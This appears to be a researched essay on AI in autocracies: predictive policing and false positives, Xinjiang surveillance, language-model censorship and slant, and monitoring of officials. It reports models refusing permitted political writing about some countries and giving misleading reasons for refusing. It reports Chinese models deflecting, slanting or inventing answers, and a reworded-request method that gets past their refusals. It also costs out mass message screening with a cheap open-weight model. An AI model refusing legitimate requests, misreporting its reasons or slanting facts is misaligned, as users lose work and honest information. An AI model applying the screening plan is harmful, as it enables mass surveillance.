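The model leaves out the insiders around a dictator, who are the people most often responsible for removing him. They have even more reason than ordinary citizens to hide their opinions, and a ruler who misjudges them may get no warning from a jeering crowd. Software that scans officials' messages might expose some plots, but senior officials are likely to know what it can scan, and some of them will be in charge of it.

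## Can AI identify opponents before they act?

AI can recognise people the authorities are already looking for. It can probably also find people who have begun to organise in messages the government can read. Picking out those who might oppose the government in future is much harder, because they are rare and many have not yet done anything that sets them apart. Better software will flag fewer innocent people only if it has information that distinguishes them from real opponents. But some governments don't much mind punishing the innocent, so mistakes may restrain them less than one would expect.

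### Known suspects and unknown ones

AI policing has worked best when the police already knew what someone had done and needed only a name. The Insider reports that Belarusian security services used AI to search pictures of protest marches from 2020 and 2021, identifying people even when their faces were partly covered. Some went to prison years after marching. When the arrest of Istanbul's mayor set off protests, Turkish security services compared street footage with social media profiles and detained about 2,000 protesters and journalists.

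Mistakes in this kind of search are fairly easy to correct. If a camera misidentifies a passer-by as a fugitive, an officer can check the person's fingerprints. The police have no similar check for a prediction that someone will lead a protest next year. They can interrogate the person, but a loyal citizen and a careful opponent will give the same answers.

### The calibration dilemma

Software that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which the police act. A low threshold flags more innocent people as threats (false positives), which wastes officers' time, and punishing these people may turn them against the government. Raising the threshold reduces these errors but causes the software to miss more real threats (false negatives). Anastasopoulos and Lian call this tradeoff the autocrat's "calibration dilemma".

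The dilemma is severe because real threats are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. That is a base rate, or share of the population with the trait, of one in 100,000. Suppose the system is right 99 percent of the time, both about opponents and about everyone else:

- Opponents flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- Innocent people flagged: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

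Only about one in every 1,000 people flagged is an opponent. Suppose a higher threshold flags 0.1 percent of innocent people but misses four of the ten opponents. The police would then investigate about 1,000 innocent people instead of 10,000, but four opponents would be free to organise.

The result depends on how many people the government is looking for. If it wants to find everyone who would join a protest, and 10,000 of the million would, the same 99 percent test flags 9,900 of them and 9,900 other people, so half the flags are correct.

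Anastasopoulos and Lian give two further reasons why prediction fails. Officials distort the data to please their superiors, and citizens who know what the software looks for use coded language, wear masks or leave their phones at home. But hiding can also look suspicious. Human Rights Watch (2020) found that police in China's Xinjiang region treated repeatedly switching off a phone as a reason for detention. Leaving a phone at home is therefore safest when many people with nothing to hide do it too.

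### Can better AI overcome the base rate?

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI cannot identify opponents before they act: "No amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events." That is true of a single test with a fixed error rate, but a government can test the flagged people again. If a second check is also 99 percent accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, only about 100 of the 10,000 innocent people remain flagged. A third such check leaves about one. Each check also misses 1 percent of the remaining opponents, so after all three an average of 9.7 of the original ten are still flagged.

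The same calculation in odds shows how evidence can make up for the rarity of opponents. Before any checks, the odds that a given person is an opponent are 1 to 99,999. An opponent is 99 times as likely as an innocent person to fail each check (0.99/0.01), so each failure multiplies the odds by 99. After three failures, the odds that the person is an opponent are 99³ to 99,999, or about 9.7 to 1.

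This works only if the checks make independent mistakes. A journalist who interviews dissidents may look like an opponent to any system that reads her messages. If two checks each wrongly flag a share e of innocent people, the share that both wrongly flag is

e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. It is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if both checks flag exactly the same innocent people. This is a simplified form of an equation that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had pairs of language models judge whether statements were true, and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the models' mistakes. With e at 1 percent, a correlation of 0.25 would leave about 2,600 innocent people after the second check instead of 100.

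More checks might not help. Suppose the correlation arises because every check wrongly flags the same 2,500 or so innocent people, while mistakes about everyone else are independent. A third check would then leave about 2,500 innocent people on the list, and further checks would not remove them.

Using models from different companies only partly solves the problem. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had been guessing.

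Forecasting may be a closer comparison, since it also involves predicting events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 between people. None of these studies asked models to identify dissidents, so the correlation for that task is unknown. But their results make it unlikely that several models reading the same messages would make nearly independent errors.

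A government would gain more from checking a different source of information, such as bank records or an informer. So Anastasopoulos and Lian are wrong that the rarity of opponents guarantees many false alarms. They are right to the extent that checks share mistakes, or that the data don't distinguish opponents from everyone else.

The data may be enough to find people who are already organising, because organisers have to contact others. It is much less likely to reveal someone who will decide to protest only after food prices double. Many of the Romanians who jeered Ceauşescu probably had no plan to do so that morning, so reading their messages beforehand would not have revealed one.

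### The cost of reading everybody's messages

Even a government that could intercept every message used to lack the staff to read them all. Language models have mostly removed that obstacle. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model V4.1-Flash in September 2026. According to Franzen (2026) in VentureBeat, it costs $0.15 per million tokens (words or fragments of words) of new text read and $0.60 per million tokens written, outside peak hours.

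For a rough estimate of the cost of screening every message in a country of 50 million people, assume that:

- each person sends 50 messages a day, averaging 20 tokens (about 15 words);
- the model reads each person's messages once a day, along with 500 tokens of instructions;
- it replies with 50 tokens, enough for a risk score and a short reason.

The model then reads 1,500 tokens per person per day, for $0.000225, and writes 50, for $0.00003. For the whole country this comes to $12,750 a day, or about $4.7 million a year, which is nine cents per person. Peak rates would double the cost. If the model also wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each person every day, the off-peak cost would be about $15 million a year.

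A human reader would need about three minutes to read one person's daily messages, so reading the whole country's would take 2.5 million hours a day. Allowing for days off, that is full-time work for about 500,000 readers. At $10,000 a year each, they would cost $5 billion a year, roughly a thousand times as much as the model. A network of informers as dense as the Stasi's would need more than 500,000 people, who would cost over $50 million a year even at $100 each. But informers can also report what people say at home, which no message scanner can do.

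The estimate leaves out the cost of collecting and storing the messages. It also assumes that the government can read them, which end-to-end encryption prevents unless the police get into the phones or push people onto a domestic app. The government would not need DeepSeek's cooperation, because DeepSeek (2026) published the model's files for anyone to download. Running the model on the government's own machines might cost more or less than the listed price.

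The model is cheap enough to use for investigating the people it flags as well. In a country of this size, a 1 percent error rate would flag about 500,000 innocent people. Rereading a year of their messages would cost about five cents each, or $27,000 in total. Anastasopoulos and Lian expected alerts to pile up while people verified them, and language models could shorten that queue considerably. But a second reading of the same messages is far from an independent check. If the two readings' errors had a correlation of 0.25, about 129,000 innocent people would still be flagged. Investigating them at one week per case would occupy about 2,800 officers for a year, which a determined police state could manage.

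The 99 percent accuracy in these examples is an assumption. A government would struggle to check it, because counting the mistakes would require knowing who its opponents really were.

### Prediction in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, China came close to predictive policing of a whole population. Human Rights Watch (2019) reports that the authorities subjected 13 million Turkic Muslims, most of them Uyghurs, to a campaign against what they called violent terrorism. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and other sources, then gave the police lists of people it flagged as suspicious.

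Secret bulletins leaked to ICIJ, an international group of investigative journalists, show that the system produced 24,412 names in one week in June 2017. The police sent 15,683 of these people to internment camps and formally arrested another 706. The Irish Times' *China Cables* adds that they put 2,096 under surveillance and were temporarily unable to detain 5,508. The officials who reviewed the names seem to have cleared very few of them.

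The reasons for detention suggest that this was not because the software was accurate. Human Rights Watch examined a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. It included people detained for studying the Quran without permission, using a VPN or being born after the 1980s. One woman was detained for receiving four calls from a foreign number, which belonged to her sister. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason in about 10 percent of cases, but did not accuse even these people of committing or plotting violence.

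An official who worked with the system told Human Rights Watch that local quotas led the police to arrest people almost at random, including drunkards and "people who are lazy". Later, exhausted officials invented the results of their checks. If the system had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in the fields and record that all was well if he said yes. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six state AI systems, including Xinjiang's, and found that human oversight meant little when the people using a system did not follow its safeguards, so a human reviewer is not necessarily an independent check.

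The leaked documents also give a rough base rate. One bulletin reported 1,869,100 Uyghur users of a file-sharing app called Zapya, of whom 32 had joined what the government considered terrorist organisations. That is about 17 per million, not far from the ten per million in Anastasopoulos and Lian's example.

The police also searched phones. Human Rights Watch (2023) analysed records of nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones in Xinjiang's capital, Urumqi, over nine months in 2017 and 2018. An app looked for exact copies of about 50,000 files that the police considered violent or terrorist, and found matches on 1,400 phones. Only 4 percent of those phones, or about 56, held files that called for violence, although Human Rights Watch could not identify some of the files on nearly half of the 1,400. Another 12 percent held ordinary religious material. The app probably made few matching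 errors, but possessing one of these files is weak evidence that someone is planning violence, and more accurate matching would not change that.

### When a ruler does not mind punishing the innocent

False positives create a dilemma only for a ruler who wants to avoid them. Foreign observers believe that Xinjiang's camps held more than a million people, or about 8 percent of the Turkic Muslims there. A test that wrongly flagged 1 percent would not have troubled a government prepared to detain so many.

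The Chinese government says that Xinjiang went three years without a terrorist attack after the campaign began. Even if this is true, prediction may have had little to do with it. According to ICIJ, police in some villages had orders to detain nearly 40 percent of adults. Detaining that many people at random would also catch about 40 percent of the dissidents.

Few governments could treat most of their citizens this way. Uyghurs are under 1 percent of China's population, so the party could imprison them without losing most of its supporters, workers and soldiers. If it detained the same share of the whole country as it did of Uyghurs, it would hold more than 100 million prisoners.

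Punishing innocent people also weakens the reason to obey. If opponents have a 50 percent chance of detention and loyal citizens have a 1 percent chance, loyalty lowers the risk by 49 percentage points. If police quotas raise the chance for loyal citizens to 40 percent, loyalty lowers the risk by only 10 points.

But uncertainty about the rules can make people more careful, as long as being careful still seems to help. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told ICIJ that the apparent randomness was deliberate: "you don't know when you're not OK." Someone who doesn't know which app or phone call is dangerous may avoid them all.

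### Health codes, blank paper and headscarves

During the COVID-19 pandemic, an app gave people in China a green, yellow or red code that determined where they could go. In June 2022, people whose savings were frozen in a banking scandal in Henan province planned to protest in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou. Many then found that their codes had turned red. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, put the number of affected depositors at 1,317.

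Officials already knew who the depositors were, so they did not need to predict anything. The red codes kept many away, and some people who reached Zhengzhou by train could not leave the station. Even so, several thousand depositors protested in the city the following month, as Patricia Thornton describes in China Leadership Monitor, and police and men in white shirts beat many of them. The Communist Party's own investigators objected to the misuse of the codes. Zhang reports in the South China Morning Post that at least five officials and civil servants were punished.

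That November, people in several cities protested against lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for. The "white paper" protests were hard to predict because so many people shared the same grievance and few of them had a record of activism. Participants were easier to identify afterwards, though Human Rights Watch notes that the police seem to have done some of this by searching people's phones by hand. The authorities have since adapted, and The Insider reports that Chinese cameras can now send an alert when someone unfolds a banner, before anyone has read it.

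On 7 December the government lifted many of its COVID-19 restrictions, while continuing to detain protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern "threshold whiplash". In their account, a government sets a low threshold, provokes a backlash from people it has wrongly restricted, and abruptly loosens its controls. Errors in the health codes did put some people in quarantine. But much of the anger was about the lockdowns themselves, which would have been just as strict with perfect software. The economic damage was another reason to end them. The protests are better evidence that surveillance can miss a sudden mass movement than that false positives caused one.

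Iran's hijab cameras had an easier task, because an uncovered head is visible and much more common than plotting a revolution. Suppose 20 percent of women break the dress code and the cameras are right 99 percent of the time. Out of a million women, they would correctly flag 198,000 and wrongly flag 8,000, so 96 percent of flags would be correct. According to The Insider, the system can also issue fines, block bank accounts and send court summonses without police involvement. Many women still defied the code. The government could identify them, but it was not willing to punish so many people harshly enough to make them all comply.

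### Obedience without detection

People decide what to risk based on how closely they think the government is watching them, and they may think it sees much more than it does. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the panopticon, in which one guard could observe any inmate at any time. Inmates could not tell when he was looking, so they would have to behave as if he always was. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that autocrats use AI the same way, exaggerating its powers so that citizens censor themselves. They call this the "panopticon bluff".

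A bluff like this can fail when people test it. Each person who breaks a rule and goes unpunished gives others reason to think the risk is lower, which is also why Chen and Zhan expected monitoring in China to deter people less over time. In Iran, anyone on a Tehran street could see women with uncovered heads.

Cheap language models make part of the bluff true. A government that claimed to read every message was almost certainly lying when this required half a million readers. It could now read them all for a few million dollars a year. It could prove this by sending people warnings that quoted their private messages, but people would then write less candidly.

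## Do language models weaken censorship or extend it?

Language models can weaken censorship or extend it, depending on who built them and who can use them. Models built under Chinese law extend it, and some newer ones do so in a way users are less likely to notice. Foreign models answer most of the questions that Chinese ones refuse, but they tend to describe an authoritarian government more favorably when asked about it in its country's language.

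### Two ways politics gets in

A language model learns in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. If most of the published text about a government in some language is favourable, the model becomes most likely to write favourable sentences about that government in that language. In the second stage, the company trains the model on examples of good answers, or rewards the answers that raters prefer. Companies use this stage to teach a model to be polite, to refuse to help build a bomb, or to avoid discussing the 1989 massacre near Tiananmen Square. They can also add filters that check questions and answers while people are using the model.

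Slanted training text should affect a model's answers most in the language of that text, whichever company built the model. Deliberate restrictions should vary more by company and topic, and should appear in other languages too. Slanted text can affect a model without any decision by the company, so a government that censors its newspapers can influence a foreign model it doesn't know exists.

### State media in the training text

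*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) presents six studies of how this happens. The researchers first searched the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text used to train models, for five-word sequences that also appeared in news scripted or curated by the Chinese state. About 3.1 million documents matched, or one in 61, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24 percent matched.

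Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. Given the first half of a distinctive phrase from state-coordinated media, the models completed it 3 to 10 percent of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. The training text evidently included the phrases, though perhaps from other websites that had copied them.

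In the third study, an experiment, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, on state-coordinated news. After only 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if the training had no effect. The original model described China as an autocracy. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that after 64,000 documents, the retrained model described China as democratic and referred to the party's idea of "people's democracy". The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

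This is good evidence that state media can slant a model's output, but it probably exaggerates the size of the effect. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* points out that recently added documents influence a model more. The same 6,400 documents would presumably have had less effect if they had been scattered through the original training text.

Two further studies asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. Human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3 percent of comparisons. The pattern also appeared with questions from real users.

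The last study covered 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. The less free a country's press, the more that answers in its own language favoured the government, compared with answers in English. In countries with a very free press, there was little difference.

These models were old by the time the research appeared, so the team repeated the work on newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Solomon Messing, a co-author, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government slant across 38 countries, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The newer models had also memorised much more state media. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine current models in both Chinese and English, which suggests that something besides Chinese-language text influenced it.

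The correlation is impressively strong, but the comparison with English makes it harder to interpret. Much of the English text about a country like Turkmenistan probably comes from foreign journalists and human rights groups, so the gap may partly reflect unusually critical English answers. The rerun also left out questions that a model refused. According to *Cross-National Audit*, which describes the method, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5 percent. DeepSeek's results therefore probably omit many of the most sensitive questions.

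The problem may be worst in languages with little independent writing online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified 118 million state media articles in text collections used to train language models. They made up 7.8 percent of the web text in Belarusian and 17.8 percent in Uyghur. A Uyghur exile who asks a model about Xinjiang in Uyghur may get an answer based partly on accounts from the government that ran the camps.

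Comparing answers across languages has another weakness, because a translated question may not mean quite the same thing. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, largely avoided this by asking seven Western models the same questions in two Chinese scripts. People in mainland China write in Simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT described their music and festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han Chinese. It described mass detention and accused the government of genocide when the question was in Traditional characters.

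The study, from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, also used software trained to distinguish a censored Chinese encyclopedia from Chinese Wikipedia. In a test on news articles, the software correctly distinguished Chinese state media from the New York Times 91 percent of the time. It rated answers from GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and two Gemini models as more like censored text when the question was in Simplified rather than Traditional characters. But it rated answers from two Claude models as more like censored text when the question was in Traditional characters, and most models refused more questions in Traditional characters. The study therefore supports the idea that censored text affects models, but less consistently than the Nature research does.

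Eddie Yang, who co-led that research, had earlier found that censorship software works less well when fear keeps people from writing what they think. With a language model, the same silence helps the government, because the model learns from the praise that people still write.

### Chinese law and Chinese models

China also regulates models directly through its Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. Under Article 4, AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Companies must use lawful training data, screen out illegal content and retrain models that produce it. Article 17 requires companies to undergo a security assessment and register before releasing any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

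Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the censorship of Chinese language models as an extension of how China already censors social media. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has audited how models respond to sensitive questions. During a 2025 campaign, it reported that the company BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and that other companies had improved their blocking of political content.

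Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. The questions covered protests, dissidents and other subjects the government had censored, along with 30 less sensitive topics. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent.

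Some Chinese models also made more serious errors. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models, though BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the American range at about 8 percent. Some of these answers left out the main point, as in an account of internet controls that never mentioned the Great Firewall. Others were made up, as when one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

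If censored training text explained all this without any deliberate intervention, Chinese models should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse somewhat more in Chinese, but that difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were not simply worse or more cautious in general. The Chinese model that refused least, ChatGLM, was also the only one tested in a version released before the 2023 rules.

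The first two comparisons are fairly persuasive. The timing is weak evidence because it depends on a single university model that might have been less restrictive anyway. Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study cannot prove the rules caused the refusals.

A later experiment shows more clearly what Chinese models restrict. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests set in China, 24 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 29 percent of those set in invented towns. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but would not give one for a Chinese city.

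Chinese models also refused requests for help organising people more often than requests for help expressing an opinion, by 60 percent to 33 percent. Even when the activity supported the government, the rates were 54 percent and 24 percent. King, Pan and Roberts had found more than a decade earlier that human censors also prioritised blocking organisation over blocking opinion.

But the models allowed less plain criticism than those human censors did. They refused 42 percent of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone, even though three of the four models could reliably distinguish criticism from organising when asked to. A company that might lose its licence over one bad answer has little reason to permit harmless complaints.

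Liu and colleagues argue that this deprives the ruler of information, since tolerated criticism reveals what people are unhappy about. Whether it does depends on what the company records. Refused questions can stay in its logs, and officials who can read them may learn of complaints that people would never post.

### American models that refuse to criticise foreign rulers

American models in the same experiment refused 23 percent of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign democracy, a difference that Chinese law can't directly explain.

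The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about speech, found a similar pattern across more countries in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). For the report, researchers in Australia asked ten models, nearly all American, to write protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders. The models refused 34 percent of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which punish criticism of the authorities, compared with 14 percent of requests about Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States.

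The average combines models that behaved very differently. Osmonbekov reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and wrote all five against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests about any country, so the other models' refusals were not technically necessary.

Some models gave misleading reasons for refusing. They cited a policy against criticising any named leader, then criticised the leaders of freer countries. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, although nobody in the test was in Thailand. Nicolas Suzor, a member of the board, calls the result "censorship-by-proxy".

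The board could not tell whether the cause was training text, safety training or deliberate restriction. Concern for users' safety is one plausible explanation, because models often mentioned the danger when they advised against protesting in repressive countries. A warning like that is useful to someone in Bangkok, but refusing to write a flyer for someone in Sydney protects nobody. The test used few prompts, and companies change their models often.

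### What users can notice

People who try to visit a website their government has blocked may realise that something is missing, and a chatbot's refusal gives users a similar clue. A refusal can reveal censorship even to people with no interest in politics. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rocks carry an inscription praising Mao Zedong. Ernie Bot sometimes made censorship obvious by ending the conversation after a question and erasing it from the user's history.

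A slanted answer gives no such clue. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested how models describe politically sensitive images and subjects. Some answers called the tanks in Beijing in 1989 a "military parade" or an internment camp in Xinjiang a vocational training centre. The researchers counted refusals separately from answers that promoted the government's account. They found the following in four successive versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba:

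| Model | Refused | Promoted the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

If we ignore any overlap between the two columns, refusals fell from about 65 percent to 12 percent of the restricted or slanted answers. A user of the newest version would therefore have received far more censored answers but noticed fewer of them.

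This trend calls for caution because it comes from one company's small open-weight models, which also differed in size and design. The newer versions wrote much longer answers, which left more room for slant. Judging slant is also subjective, and human experts often disagreed. The AI judges that scored the answers missed more than half of those that most of the experts identified as slanted, so the true rates may be higher. Refusals have not disappeared from all Chinese models, as DeepSeek V4 Pro shows.

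Chinese models' refusals are also less obvious in Chinese than English-language tests suggest. Liu and colleagues found that these models deflected 23 percent of political requests in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English. For example, a model may send the user to official channels, which the user may not recognize as a refusal.

A chatbot also replaces a list of sources with a single answer. Someone using a search engine can see which results come from state media and open one from a foreign newspaper instead. A chatbot combines the sources in its own words. Some chatbots now search the web and show links, which partly restores this choice, but the links may favour state media. FDD's *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), from a Washington think tank, notes that many Western newspapers charge readers and block AI companies' software, while state media are free. *The World as Viewed by 136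 Countries* found that giving a model articles from a country's state media moved its answers towards that country's territorial claims. English-language outlets aimed at foreigners had the largest effect.

Slanted answers from language models avoid some of what made past censorship backfire. When China blocked Instagram, millions of people lost something they used every day and got VPNs to recover it. A user who receives a fluent but slanted answer has lost no such service and has no reason to look further. Roberts argued that people resist censorship only if they know about it, want the information and have a way to get it. A slanted answer can keep users from knowing about the censorship and from wanting the information.

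Slanted chatbot answers work less well when people can check them against their own lives. Workers whose wages have stopped will not believe a chatbot that tells them the factory is paying on time. In an emergency like the COVID-19 outbreak, a chatbot that repeated false official claims would probably lose people's trust. Invented facts are risky for the same reason, since anyone who has heard of Liu Xiaobo will know that a chatbot is wrong to call him Japanese. Slanted answers are therefore most useful to a government on subjects that people know little about and cannot observe, such as events before they were born or in a distant province.

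### How far can a chatbot change someone's views?

A slant matters politically only if it changes what people believe, and experiments show that conversations with AI can change beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a language model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Chatbots can weaken false beliefs, presumably including some that a government has spread.

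Fisher and colleagues (2025) had Americans discuss political questions with language models that the researchers had made partisan. Participants tended to move towards the model's position, even when it conflicted with their own party's.

Neither experiment shows how much influence a chatbot would have in an autocracy. The participants knew they were in a study and talked to the model for only a few minutes, whereas a student might use the same chatbot every day for years. But people who know that the government controls a chatbot may discount its answers about politics. The Beijing students in Chen and Yang's experiment did change their views after months of reading foreign news. However, no comparable experiment has given people in an autocracy a censored chatbot and an uncensored one and followed their opinions.

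Governments may not have tried very hard yet to influence foreign models through training text. The Nature team found no evidence that any of them had set out to do so. Governments have more reason to try now that the research has shown how few documents can shift a model.

### Foreign and open-weight models

The argument that language models weaken censorship rests on comparing them with the media people would otherwise use. Waight and colleagues compared models' answers in a country's own language with their answers in English, but someone who reads only Turkmen can't use the English answers and would otherwise rely on state television. If a model was trained on foreign news as well as state media, its Turkmen answers can be more biased than its English ones and still give that person far more information than any local newspaper would. Llama 2's answers in Chinese described China as an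 autocracy, at least before the researchers retrained it.

Foreign models can also be useful to people who would never look for foreign news. Most of Chen and Yang's students ignored such news even when they had a free VPN, but someone who uses a foreign chatbot for homework or programming may later ask it about a rumour. This would be a gateway effect like the one that followed the Instagram block.

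China blocks ChatGPT and most other Western chatbots, which limits how much they can weaken its censorship. It began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, about three months after the launch, and Chinese companies offered substitutes within the year. Few people had come to depend on ChatGPT before the block, so it was less likely to cause a backlash like the one that followed the Instagram ban. Russia also blocks some AI services. Most other autocracies have no domestic model as good as the foreign ones, so blocking foreign models would deprive their businesses and students of a valuable tool.

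A government might instead press foreign companies to restrict answers in its own country or language. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study in which Google's chatbot followed Russian censorship more closely when asked in Russian, and tended to spread falsehoods about Vladimir Putin's opponents. The study shows that a foreign company's model is not necessarily independent of the local censor, though it does not show that Russia had demanded anything.

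Open-weight models are harder to control because people can run them offline on their own computers, out of sight of the police. But a downloaded model keeps any censorship it learned in training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 persists across languages and passes to smaller models trained on its answers. A developer in another country could build an app on such a model and unintentionally spread Chinese restrictions.

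Users can often get around these restrictions. Software that reworded requests got Chinese models to comply with 74.5 percent of the English-language political requests they had refused. Developers can also retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing. Neither method corrects a slant that the user hasn't noticed, and both take skill and effort. For most people, a refusal is another form of friction, like a website that requires a VPN.

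## Can AI replace the people a dictator depends on?

AI can't yet replace the people a dictator depends on. It can watch officials and take over some of their desk work, but rulers still need people to make arrests and fire on crowds. They now also need engineers to keep the software running. If future AI could do all these jobs, rulers would no longer have to worry that their subordinates might refuse orders.

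The debate about the internet had no close counterpart to this question. Optimists and pessimists disagreed about whether networks would help protesters or the police more, but both assumed that governments would still need human police. Hosni Mubarak could switch off Egypt's phones in 2011, but he still needed soldiers willing to clear Tahrir Square. Blocking websites also does nothing to stop disloyal insiders, such as generals, and insiders have removed far more dictators than crowds have.

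### Loyalty and competence

Dictators often have to choose between competent subordinates and loyal ones. A good general can win wars, but he also has the best chance of leading a successful coup. Gunitsky quotes the philosopher Hannah Arendt on rulers who preferred "crackpots and fools" because mediocre people were more likely to stay loyal. In a 2011 model by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, a competent adviser is better at judging whether a plot will succeed, so he knows when to join one. An incompetent adviser may stay loyal even when he would gain from betrayal.

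For example, suppose a ruler with a capable general has a 2 percent chance each year of losing power to a rebellion and a 6 percent chance of losing it to a coup by the general. With a mediocre general, the figures are 5 percent and 1 percent. The mediocre general is the safer choice, with a total risk of 6 percent instead of 8. If software that monitored the generals' calls and bank accounts halved the risk of a coup, the capable general would become the safer choice, with a total risk of 5 percent instead of 5.5.

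China's military purges show how far a ruler may go to avoid depending on capable people. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two top military leaders with substantial operational experience. That left only one of the six members whom Xi Jinping had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, a disciplinary officer who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that Xi's distrust of his commanders explains both the purges and the military's enthusiasm for AI, and that he hopes machines can make up for losing them.

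The purges are good evidence that Xi distrusts his officers, but there is less evidence that he means to rely on machines instead. Lim's keyword search of the military's official newspaper found 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025 stating that a human commander has final authority over AI. Articles about AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the articles affirming human authority grew somewhat faster than AI coverage overall. The search shows that the military still publicly rejects replacing commanders, though it can't show what Xi or his officers privately think.

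### Software that watches officials

In *The AI Autocrat*, an October 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI offers rulers two ways to escape the choice between loyalty and competence. They can use it to monitor their subordinates or to replace them.

The best-documented attempt at monitoring is Zero Trust, a Chinese anti-corruption system described in Chen's *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*. Disciplinary officials first spent many hours labelling suspicious patterns in records to train the software. The system then compared more than 150 government databases and mapped each official's family and friends. If any of them suddenly had more savings, bought a car or bid for a government contract, it calculated the probability of corruption and alerted the authorities if this passed a set level. It could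 also check satellite images to see whether a village road the government had paid for had been built.

Zero Trust caught 8,721 officials between 2012 and early 2019, although only 30 counties and cities used it. Most of these officials kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. Over roughly the same period, the authorities disciplined more than 1.4 million people nationwide, so the system accounted for about 0.6 percent of the total while covering about 1 percent of the country. Nobody has published a comparison with similar counties that didn't use the system, so we don't know how many of these officials human investigators would have caught anyway.

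Several of the local governments under surveillance then switched the system off. Gunitsky thinks they probably did so because it worked too well. Chen also describes other problems, such as the software's inability to show why it had flagged an official and the lack of a law authorising it to search sensitive databases. But politics had limited the trial from the start, since its designers had kept it to poor and remote areas to avoid provoking powerful officials.

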